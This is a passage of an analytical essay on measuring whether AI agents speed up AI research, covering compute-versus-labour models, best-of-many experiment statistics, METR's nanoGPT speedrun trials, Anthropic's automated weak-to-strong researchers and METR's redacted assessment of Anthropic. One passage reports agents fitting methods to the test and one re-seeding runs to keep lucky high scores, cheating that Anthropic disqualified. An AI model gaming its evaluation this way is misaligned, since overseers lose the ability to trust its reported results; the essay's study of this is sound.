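The squaring assumes that Anthropic didn't also speed up the growth of its computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks Anthropic probably did, because more productive researchers make every additional chip more valuable. Methods would improve 2.5 times as fast if labour and computing power both rose 2.5-fold, whereas labour alone would have to rise 6.25-fold to produce the same gain.

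According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and computing power rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share gives 44% as the portion of the acceleration due to AI labour.

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that Anthropic added as many chips as it had reason to. If chips were hard to get, the company may have added far fewer. It is also debatable whether to subtract the effect of chips that a lab bought because of its agents from the agents' contribution. Without agents, the lab might not have bought the chips, so a comparison with that case would include their effect in AI's contribution. But a regulator deciding whether to limit computing power would want to know the chips' effect separately.

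### Testing which constraint binds

Queue waits and idle chips are the quickest signs of whether computing power or researcher time sets the pace. Long waits suggest that computing power is scarce, and idle chips suggest that researchers can't prepare experiments fast enough, but both signs can be misleading. The Princeton cluster had long queues while its chips did little work, so better scheduling might have helped as much as new hardware. Agents can also create a queue by filling a cluster with trivial runs, even if more chips wouldn't speed up progress.

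For its November report, OpenAI surveyed 101 staff about how much headcount or computing power they would give up to keep their agents. Someone who would give up half the staff thinks that agents at least double the output of those who remain. Someone who would give up half the computing power must also think that labour can replace computing power fairly well. If the two have equal shares in research output and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no increase in labour could make up for losing half the computing power.

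A stronger test is to add chips or staff and measure how much research speeds up. Suppose computing power and research labour had equal shares in a lab's production function before agents raised its research labour tenfold. The function then predicts very different gains from doubling computing power and from doubling labour.

| Elasticity | Gain in output from doubling computing power | Gain in output from doubling labour |
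|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 5% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 21% | 73% |

A lab could test whether its cluster is the bottleneck by doubling the chip quotas of some randomly chosen teams for three months and the staff or agent budgets of others. If it is, teams with more chips should complete about twice as many experiments of the same size, while teams with more labour should complete hardly any more. To estimate the elasticity, the lab would also have to compare validated results, because teams with more labour might run the same number of experiments but choose better ones.

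## Whether running more experiments produces more progress

A lab with more chips or agents can run more experiments, but running ten times as many doesn't necessarily produce ten times as much progress. The gain depends on whether a few ideas are far better than the rest and whether the lab keeps finding new ones.

### The best of many draws

The simplest model treats each experiment as a random draw from a pool of ideas. Each idea has some true gain, the lab measures it without error, and only the best idea goes into the next AI model. The table shows the expected gain from the best idea under each of two assumptions about the pool.

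| Ideas tested | Normal distribution (standard deviations above the average idea) | Pareto distribution, index 2 (multiples of the smallest gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 177 |

A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so very large gains are rare but not vanishingly rare. With an index of 2, a gain ten times as large is 100 times as rare. Going from 100 ideas to 1,000 raises the expected best gain by 29% under the normal distribution and multiplies it by 3.2 under this Pareto distribution. For a Pareto index *a* above 1, trying ten times as many ideas multiplies the expected best gain by about 10^(1/*a*), so trying more ideas helps more when the index is lower.

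The chance of finding a new best is the same under both distributions, but the size of the improvement differs. If a lab has tested 99 ideas, the hundredth has a 1% chance of beating them all, because each of the 100 is equally likely to be the best. Under the normal distribution, an idea that beats a previous best 2.5 standard deviations above the mean does so by only about 0.3 standard deviations on average. A new best is on average twice as good as the previous one under the Pareto distribution with an index of 2.

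The 29% figure uses the average idea as its baseline, and the average idea may well make a model worse. If its effect is two standard deviations below zero, the best of 100 ideas improves the model by 0.5 standard deviations and the best of 1,000 improves it by 1.2. Running ten times as many experiments then produces almost two and a half times the gain, even if the distribution of ideas has no heavy tail.

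### Fat tails in A/B tests

Internet companies face a similar choice when they run A/B tests, in which they show a changed version of a product to randomly chosen users and compare those users with the rest. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) works out how a company should divide a limited number of users among its ideas. In the paper's model, testing an idea on more users gives a more precise estimate of its effect, and the company adopts every idea it expects to help after the test.

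If the tail is thin, nearly all ideas have modest effects, and a small test is too noisy to change the company's decision about any of them. The company does better with a few large tests. If the tail is fat enough (a tail index below 3), most of the total value comes from a few ideas so good that even a small test reveals them. The company should then test many more ideas with fewer users each.

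A preliminary version, *A/B Testing* (2018), estimated the index from about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, averaging nearly 20 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The measured changes had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest was 1.5%, about 24 times as big. The estimated index was 1.15, far below 3. According to the newsletter article *The inequality of A/B testing*, which quotes the research, the top 2% of ideas produced about 75% of the gains.

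However, the answer depended on the measure. For two measures of long-run Bing use, the estimated index was about 4, which favours large tests. Engineers considered these measures more important but found them very hard to change. An AI lab could face the same problem if a few ideas greatly improve small models but have smaller, more even effects on finished products.

Adding seeds to an AI experiment is like adding users to an A/B test. If the gains from a lab's ideas are fat-tailed, the lab should test more ideas with fewer seeds each, even though it will misjudge many small gains. But running more small experiments won't reveal ideas that help only large models.

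The evidence is mixed on which distribution AI research faces. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the improvement they estimated to two changes, which suggests a very fat tail over the decade they studied. In the nanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, contestants cut training time by 57% between January 2025 and April 2026, and METR found that no single contribution accounted for more than 8%.

Both can be true if refining a settled design brings many small gains, while replacing the design occasionally brings an enormous one. A lab can't easily tell from its recent experiments how likely enormous gains are, because a few hundred experiments may include none of the rare successes that matter most.

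### Gains that accumulate and ideas that run out

The best-of-*n* model understates the value of running more experiments when a lab can combine many improvements. Suppose 3% of experiments yield a change that makes training 1% more efficient, and these gains compound. A lab that runs 100 experiments then finds three such changes and gains 3%, while one that runs 1,000 finds 30 and gains 35%.

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, tried this kind of accumulation in March 2026 with a system he called autoresearch. According to VentureBeat, an agent edits the training script of a small language model and trains the model for a fixed time, typically five minutes on one GPU. It keeps the edit if validation loss falls and otherwise reverts it. In one night, the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte.

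In a longer, two-day run, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Fortune (2026) reports that applying all 20 to a somewhat larger model cut its training time by 11%. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an average saving of about 0.6% per change. This test shows that the changes helped as a group, though some may have been kept only because of lucky results.

About 3% of the changes in the two-day run survived. In another autoresearch run, shown in a chart that Garry's List reproduces from the project's repository, the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, or 18%. Karpathy had already tuned the code for the two-day run well, according to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*. The lower rate in that run is consistent with improvements getting scarcer as the code gets better, but the two runs aren't a controlled comparison.

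When a lab searches a limited pool of improvements, each further round of experiments tends to find fewer new ones. Suppose an agent can find only 40 improvements to a piece of code, and its first 700 experiments find 20 of them. If every improvement is equally easy to find, the next 700 experiments will find about ten, and the 700 after that about five. Running 7,000 experiments instead of 700 would roughly double the number found.

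Economists have studied this problem for research in general. Charles Jones proposed an influential model in 1995, which METR writes as

growth rate of efficiency = *R* × *A*^(−*β*)

where *R* is research effort and *A* is the level of efficiency already reached. If *β* is 0, the same effort always buys the same percentage improvement. If *β* is 1, every further 1% takes twice as much effort once efficiency has doubled.

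*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measured the research effort needed to sustain progress in several fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, growth per unit of research effort had halved about every 13 years. In a field where research productivity falls like this, experiment throughput has to rise just to keep progress steady, so a lab could run more experiments every year without making faster progress.

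The speedrun hasn't followed that pattern recently. METR estimates that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, both when training lasted three minutes and when it lasted half as long. This implies a *β* close to 0, although METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Two prolific contributors said that good ideas were getting harder to find but that their own tools and intuition had improved, so they took about as long as before.

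Earlier improvements were much cheaper, at about $200 for each 1% during the first 18 records, when contributors mostly borrowed or adapted known techniques. METR's estimates of the hours come largely from an AI model that read the code changes, and the model's figures were about a third lower than the contributors' own until METR corrected for this. That kind of error would not easily explain a twelvefold rise in cost. Improvements became more expensive once contributors had used up the ideas that other researchers had already paid to develop.

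### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing. In the best-of-*n* model, a researcher with better taste draws ideas from a better distribution. If taste raises the average idea by one standard deviation, the best of 100 ideas is 3.5 standard deviations above the old average. A researcher without that advantage would need about 2,600 ideas to do as well.

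Taste can also mean choosing bolder ideas. If a researcher's ideas are no better on average but vary 30% more in quality, the best of 100 ideas is about as good as the best of 1,000 from a more cautious researcher. Bolder ideas also fail badly more often, but those failures do little harm if small tests catch them.

One speedrun contributor in METR's interviews spent about three days trying around 30 ideas, most of which failed. The one that worked, a new form of the model's attention mechanism, cut training time by 3.1%. When METR later had GPT-5.5 work on the speedrun, it tried about 650 variants of its solution, mostly different combinations of the same few settings, and gained about 1%.

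The comparison somewhat favors the person, because METR asked about successful records and the agent started from a later, better-tuned version of the code. But the agent's problem wasn't a shortage of experiments. One of the two contributors said of the human effort, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The two had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all of their own records.

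METR ran these trials to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The agents started from a record training time of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026, and could use 32 GPUs and spend up to $10,000 on a run.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300. Both figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1% improvement cost people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. For two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions.

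The newer agents gained a roughly constant amount each time their spending doubled, while people gained a roughly constant amount for each additional $2,500. The agents' pattern is close to what the best-of-*n* model predicts for a thin tail, where each tenfold increase in draws adds a fixed or shrinking amount. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a cheaper setup would have reached the same improvements, but probably wouldn't have raised the largest improvement the agents found.

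The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and judged about 70% good enough to merge, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". These changes were less likely than people's new designs to help with other models. A count of accepted changes would therefore have overstated the agents' contribution to research outside the contest.

Prime Intellect's trials on the speedrun's optimiser track covered 153 runs by 18 models. They came closer to separating research taste from the number of experiments, because the ranking barely changed when every model had equally many. Fable 5 eventually got down to 2,726 training steps and Opus 5 to 2,920, compared with a human record of 2,600.

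Chance affected the results, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs of each model and continued only the most promising. But two runs of the same model differed by about 43 steps after 100 experiments, much less than the 194-step difference between the final results of Fable 5 and Opus 5.

Almost all of the models found the same winning ideas, so the gap between them came less from coming up with ideas than from testing them well and keeping track of weak signals. Late in its run, Fable 5 also began testing pairs of changes that made the model being trained worse individually but better together. Autoresearch, which keeps or reverts one change at a time, would have discarded both changes. Retesting one old idea late in the run saved another 31 steps.

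Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment more directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article also describes the score as how often Claude "matched" the human's judgment, which would be a weaker result than beating it. A better choice at one step does not necessarily make the whole project better, because later choices depend on earlier ones.

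### Parallel researchers who have the same idea

Adding researchers raises the number of experiments faster than the number of different ideas, because some researchers will try the same thing. Jones models this by raising the number of researchers to a power, *λ*, that may be less than 1. If *λ* is 0.5, nine researchers produce three times as many new ideas as one.

If nine agents each choose one of ten ideas at random, they will cover only about six on average, because some will choose the same idea. Copies of the same AI model will probably cover fewer, because they tend to favour the same ideas. In the best-of-*n* model with normally distributed gains, the best of 100 draws with a correlation of 0.5 is, on average, only about as good as the best of 16 independent draws.

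An Anthropic project published in April 2026 tested whether running more experiments produces more progress. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on an AI safety problem called weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a small language model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and the task is to train a larger model on those labels so that it performs much better than the small one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

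In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers. A method scores 0 if the larger model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it ends up as good as it would be after training on correct labels. They report that two of the team spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The paper's agents, which shared findings and code on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

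The agents had more time than the people. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also adapting existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Few research problems are as easy to test as this one. Anthropic chose it because a program could score every attempt automatically, and each training run took less than two hours.

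In the main experiment, each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also ran nine agents without assigned directions. These agents improved more slowly and soon settled on a few similar approaches, such as training the larger model on its own predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents without directions reached almost three times the human score, or below 0.7.

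Both teams had nine agents and the same tools, so the difference came from how varied their ideas were. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried giving agents a long list of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance. This worked much worse than vague directions, partly because the list was heavily skewed towards a few approaches.

Anthropic suggests that a large volume of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. The 0.97 result supports this for problems that can be scored quickly and automatically, but the comparison between the two teams shows that volume alone wasn't enough. People supplied some of the taste by choosing nine different directions.

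*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier Prime Intellect project that ran for two weeks in spring 2026. Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments on the speedrun's optimiser track, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the human record at the time, and Codex reached 2,950.

Both agents' best recipes relied heavily on methods that people had submitted to the competition, which the agents could read. Claude Code found one of the most useful methods only because it had stopped working and, after Prime Intellect restarted it, looked at new submissions. In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

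In the August trials, where agents had no internet access, GPT-5.5's best result was a weaker 3,234 steps. That run lasted about a day, with less human intervention and no results from earlier rounds to build on, so losing access to other people's ideas explains only part of the gap. Still, the model did far better when it could draw on a community of researchers than when it worked alone, and the number of experiments it ran would not explain that difference.

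The May agents also tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. Only about 5% of experiments removed components. One thorough round of removals and retuning saved Claude Code about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

### Screening with an imperfect test

So far, the best-of-*n* model has assumed that the lab measures each idea's true gain. In practice, it picks the idea with the best result on a small, quick test. If test results and true gains both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of *ρ*, then

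expected true gain of the winner = *ρ* × expected best test result

with both measured in standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 ideas has an expected true gain of 1.6. A lab with a better test, whose results have a correlation of 0.65 with true gains, can get that from 100 ideas.

The nine agents had an imperfect test of this kind, because they could check their scores as often as they liked and gradually fit their methods to the test questions. One agent repeatedly trained with different seeds, kept the model that scored highest by chance and used it to train the next. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found.

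The agents had developed their methods on judgments about which of two chat replies people preferred. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tested whether two of the methods also worked on mathematics and code. On mathematics, the best method scored 0.94 and the second 0.75. On code, the best scored 0.47, about twice the human baseline, and the second made the model worse.

The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. The method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may not have been tested at that scale. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they didn't extract the larger model's judgments well enough, and they tried only one way of doing so. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the methods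 can't transfer, but nobody could have predicted the failure from the 0.97 score.

Drug research produced fewer new drugs per dollar even as its experiments became faster and cheaper. In the 1980s and 1990s, new techniques let each chemist make about 800 times as many candidate compounds a year. From the mid-1990s, automated screening cut the cost of testing a compound against a protein about tenfold. Yet Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold in total.

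Some of the explanations Scannell and colleagues gave have little to do with screening. A new drug has to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones. Regulators tolerate less risk than they used to, and companies had responded to competition by adding staff and money without looking closely at the returns. But the researchers also argued that the industry had relied too much on testing huge numbers of compounds against isolated proteins, which often fails to predict what a drug will do in a patient.

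Scannell and Jim Bosley followed this up with a mathematical model in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They found that when good candidates are rare, changing the correlation between a test's results and outcomes in patients by 0.1 can matter as much as changing the number of candidates tested tenfold, or even a hundredfold. A company that replaced a slow but fairly predictive test with a fast, less predictive one could easily screen far more compounds and find fewer drugs.

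AI labs have some advantages over drug developers. A drug candidate can take years to fail in clinical trials, whereas a lab can often find out within weeks that a promising method doesn't work in a larger model, and then improve its small tests. Successful changes to a training recipe can also be combined, while one approved drug rarely makes the next one better. Even in drug research, the decline ended around 2010, as Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020). They suggested that better information about which biological targets cause disease was one reason.

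## Whether activity rises and falls with measured progress

Medical researchers have long had to decide when a quick measurement can stand in for a slow one. A trial that measures deaths can take years, so researchers often track a surrogate endpoint that changes sooner, such as blood pressure.

A surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse. Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned about 1,500 patients who had responded well to encainide or flecainide to stay on the drug or take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on the placebo.

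### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice worked out when a surrogate can safely replace an outcome. Statisticians usually summarise his answer as four conditions. These apply to AI research if agents are the treatment, experiment throughput is the surrogate and algorithmic progress is the outcome.

| Condition | In a drug trial | In an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment changes the surrogate | The drug lowers blood pressure | Agents raise experiment throughput |
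| The treatment changes the outcome | Patients on the drug have fewer strokes | Agents speed up algorithmic progress |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | People with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes | Months with more experiments bring more progress |
| The treatment makes no further difference once the surrogate is known | At the same blood pressure, patients have the same risk with or without the drug | At the same throughput, teams make the same progress with or without agents |

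The heart drugs met the third condition but not the fourth. Irregular beats predicted death, but the drugs also affected patients in ways that don't show up in a count of irregular beats.

Experiment throughput probably fails the fourth condition too, because agents can change how much progress each experiment produces. Throughput would understate the effect of an agent that catches bugs or picks better ideas, and overstate the effect of one that launches trivial variations. Suppose teams with agents make 40% more progress than teams without them, and still make 30% more when compared only with teams that ran equally many experiments. A lab that measured only throughput would then miss about three quarters of the agents' effect.

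### Why a correlation isn't enough

The third condition gets the most attention because it looks easy to check. A lab could plot its experiment count against the quality of its models and see whether they rise together. They almost certainly would, even if the lab had learned nothing from its experiments, because more computing power lets it run more experiments and also train larger models.

Here are six invented months at a growing lab.

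| Month | Experiments | Change | Capability score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 150 | |
| 2 | 110 | +10 | 152 | +2 |
| 3 | 118 | +8 | 155 | +3 |
| 4 | 131 | +13 | 156 | +1 |
| 5 | 140 | +9 | 159 | +3 |
| 6 | 152 | +12 | 161 | +2 |

The correlation between the experiment count and the score is 0.99. The correlation between their monthly changes is −0.92, so the score rose least in the months when the count rose most. Comparing changes removes the shared upward trend, but computing power can still affect both numbers. If a new data centre opens in March, both may jump that spring, so the analyst also has to compare months in which the lab had similar amounts of computing power.

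### Estimating compute efficiency

The most direct way to estimate a gain in compute efficiency is to train models of several sizes with last year's recipe and with this year's, fit a curve to each set of results, and compare how much computing power each recipe needs to reach the same loss.

Suppose the old recipe's loss falls by 0.05 each time computing power doubles, and the new recipe's loss is 0.04 lower at the same computing power. Switching to the new recipe lowers loss as much as 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 of a doubling would, which is an efficiency gain of 2^0.8, or about 1.74-fold. If the measured difference in loss could be off by 0.01 in either direction, the gain could be anywhere from about 1.5-fold to twofold.

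Outsiders who can't retrain models can estimate progress from published results. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The longest halving time in the interval is nearly three times the shortest, so a doubling of the pace could easily go unnoticed in data like these.

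Because these gains multiply, progressing "twice as fast" means making two years' progress in one. A lab that used to improve its efficiency threefold a year would have to improve it ninefold a year.

### Capability indexes

Loss on ordinary text also misses much of what developers now work on, such as training models to reason through problems or act as agents. Indexes that combine many benchmarks cover more of this. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and chooses all three to fit the scores that models actually got:

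expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 145, a model at 150 should score about 62% and a model at 160 about 82%. But a model at 190 should score 98.9% and one at 200 should score 99.6%, a difference that a few mislabelled questions could hide. An index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks. This is especially a problem in AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

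An index measures overall capability, so its score rises when a lab trains a larger model with the same methods. To measure algorithmic progress, an analyst has to subtract the effect of training compute. An index is also something of a surrogate itself, for performance in real work. Naam finds that task lengths extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents complete in real internal work at an 80% success rate, and 41 times as long as those Google's agents complete.

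OpenAI and Anthropic each keep their own version of the ECI. This lets a company score its unreleased models, which gives it more data points and more recent ones. But outsiders can't safely compare two companies' versions unless they know that the benchmarks overlap.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most thorough outside attempt to measure an AI company's rate of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

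Anthropic gave METR data on each main stage of training, including the computing power used. It also shared benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up research, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

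The confidence interval covers only statistical uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says two things could explain the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

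Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the company as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which sounds like a claim about all of its work, not just well-specified tasks.

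METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other non-AI factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also reported that AI still needed human help to make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

The 80% matters because this year's pace might have differed from last year's even without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold increase on a logarithmic scale, it made progress about 1.67 times as fast, and other causes supplied the remaining factor of 1.14. Tadepalli's lower share for AI labour, 44%, would give a factor of about 1.33.

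### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic may therefore already have both some measure of the middle of the research process and an estimate of what it produced, which outsiders would need to compare the two. The full data might still not settle whether they rise and fall together. METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together.

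Other circumstances limit how far readers can rely on METR's judgment. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

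Anthropic's risk reporting offers some evidence of how much a company's wording can hide. In August, its public report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

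The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might reach the threshold imminently, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk.

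Anthropic's evidence has improved since its February risk report, which relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey offered little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

### Other explanations for the faster rise

Before METR's assessment, Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether an apparent acceleration might be a fluke, one company catching up with others, or the effect of an unusually large rise in training compute. METR's data make the compute explanation less likely, but the catch-up explanation is harder to dismiss.

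In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's recent speedup may come from the same improvement in training that OpenAI made a year earlier. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled, so each company has had one doubling. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, because agents were not good enough then.

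An analysis by Epoch AI supports part of this account. Epoch AI fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures, including the ECI, showed strong evidence of acceleration, which reasoning models seemed to be driving. This would also help explain why METR's estimate dropped to 1.4 with every developer included, since OpenAI's faster period falls largely inside the baseline.

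METR and nostalgebraist may largely agree on how Anthropic's faster progress began, since METR also thinks non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. They disagree on the more important question of what has sustained it. METR credits AI, but its reasons are redacted, so readers can't check them.

Anthropic's models may instead have improved in one jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz accepts that a jump with no lasting change in pace would fit the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well. When dprkay allowed ten weeks for the new model to affect research, the rise was 1.69 times as steep.

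These curves are based on very few points, some of which are not independent. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying model. dprkay also notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment named hiring as a major factor.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the steps by which AI could speed up its own development: better models supply more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better models. If labour alone has roughly doubled the pace, Davidson argues, computing power can't be as strict a bottleneck as some economists believe, though it may become one later. But the same model scores would also result if agents had contributed less and research effort had become more productive, for example because reinforcement learning opened up easy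 gains.

### Activity and outcomes side by side

The published figures for the three companies can at least be lined up.

| Company | Activity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2021–2024 level; Claude led 26% of research and development work in August 2026 | AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 |
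| OpenAI | Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but had nearly levelled out since July by Grendel1209's reading | The public index has risen about twice as fast since 2024, with no second speed-up, by nostalgebraist's reading |
| Google | Agents could complete tasks of about 9 minutes at an 80% success rate in autumn 2026, by Naam's ratios | The company found no significant end-to-end acceleration in October 2026 |

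At Anthropic, activity and measured progress both rose, activity much more so, but the two were measured over different periods. Going by the figures in Kwa (2026), code output was already about 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, so it roughly tripled during the period in which capability scores rose 1.9 times as fast.

Agent use at OpenAI grew sharply in 2026, with no obvious change in how fast the public index rose. This fits what OpenAI wrote in September, that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of code and experiments because research has many possible bottlenecks. Agents may also have sped up research in ways that haven't yet reached released models.

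Three companies with one comparison each can't establish a correlation, especially when each row measures something different. Anthropic's row has no experiment count. Google's outcome is a judgment by the company rather than a measured rate. OpenAI comes closest to publishing data on both activity and progress, but changes in who runs experiments or how large they are could create or hide a correlation.

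The comparison is also harder because an improvement found in August may not appear in a finished model until winter. dprkay guesses that this delay is three to six months for improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and shorter for later stages. With twelve months of data and a six-month delay, only six pairs of months remain to compare. An analyst who doesn't know the delay might try every value from one to six months and keep the best fit. If the six tests were independent, at least one would be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance about 26% of the time.

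### Data that would permit a test

A lab could do much better by treating each research team in each month as one observation. For each one, it would record the number of experiments in each fixed size band, the number of results that met a fixed standard of evidence, GPU-hours, staff and agent use. It would also measure how much the team's accepted changes improved compute efficiency, by training a reference model with and without them.

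The measurement need not take much compute. Five runs of each version at the size of Hugging Face's standard trial take about 3,000 GPU-hours, so ten teams would need 360,000 GPU-hours a year. That is less than 0.5% of Epoch AI's lowest estimate for the GPT-4.5 training run. Trials this small would miss gains that appear only at large scale, so the lab would need to repeat some of them with bigger models.

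The number of months depends on how strong the relationship is. To detect a correlation *r* with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, a lab needs about

*n* = (2.8 ÷ arctanh *r*)² + 3

observations. The last column below allows for teams that share a cluster and tools and so tend to have good months together. If results within a month have a correlation of 0.2, ten teams supply roughly as much information as 3.6 independent ones.

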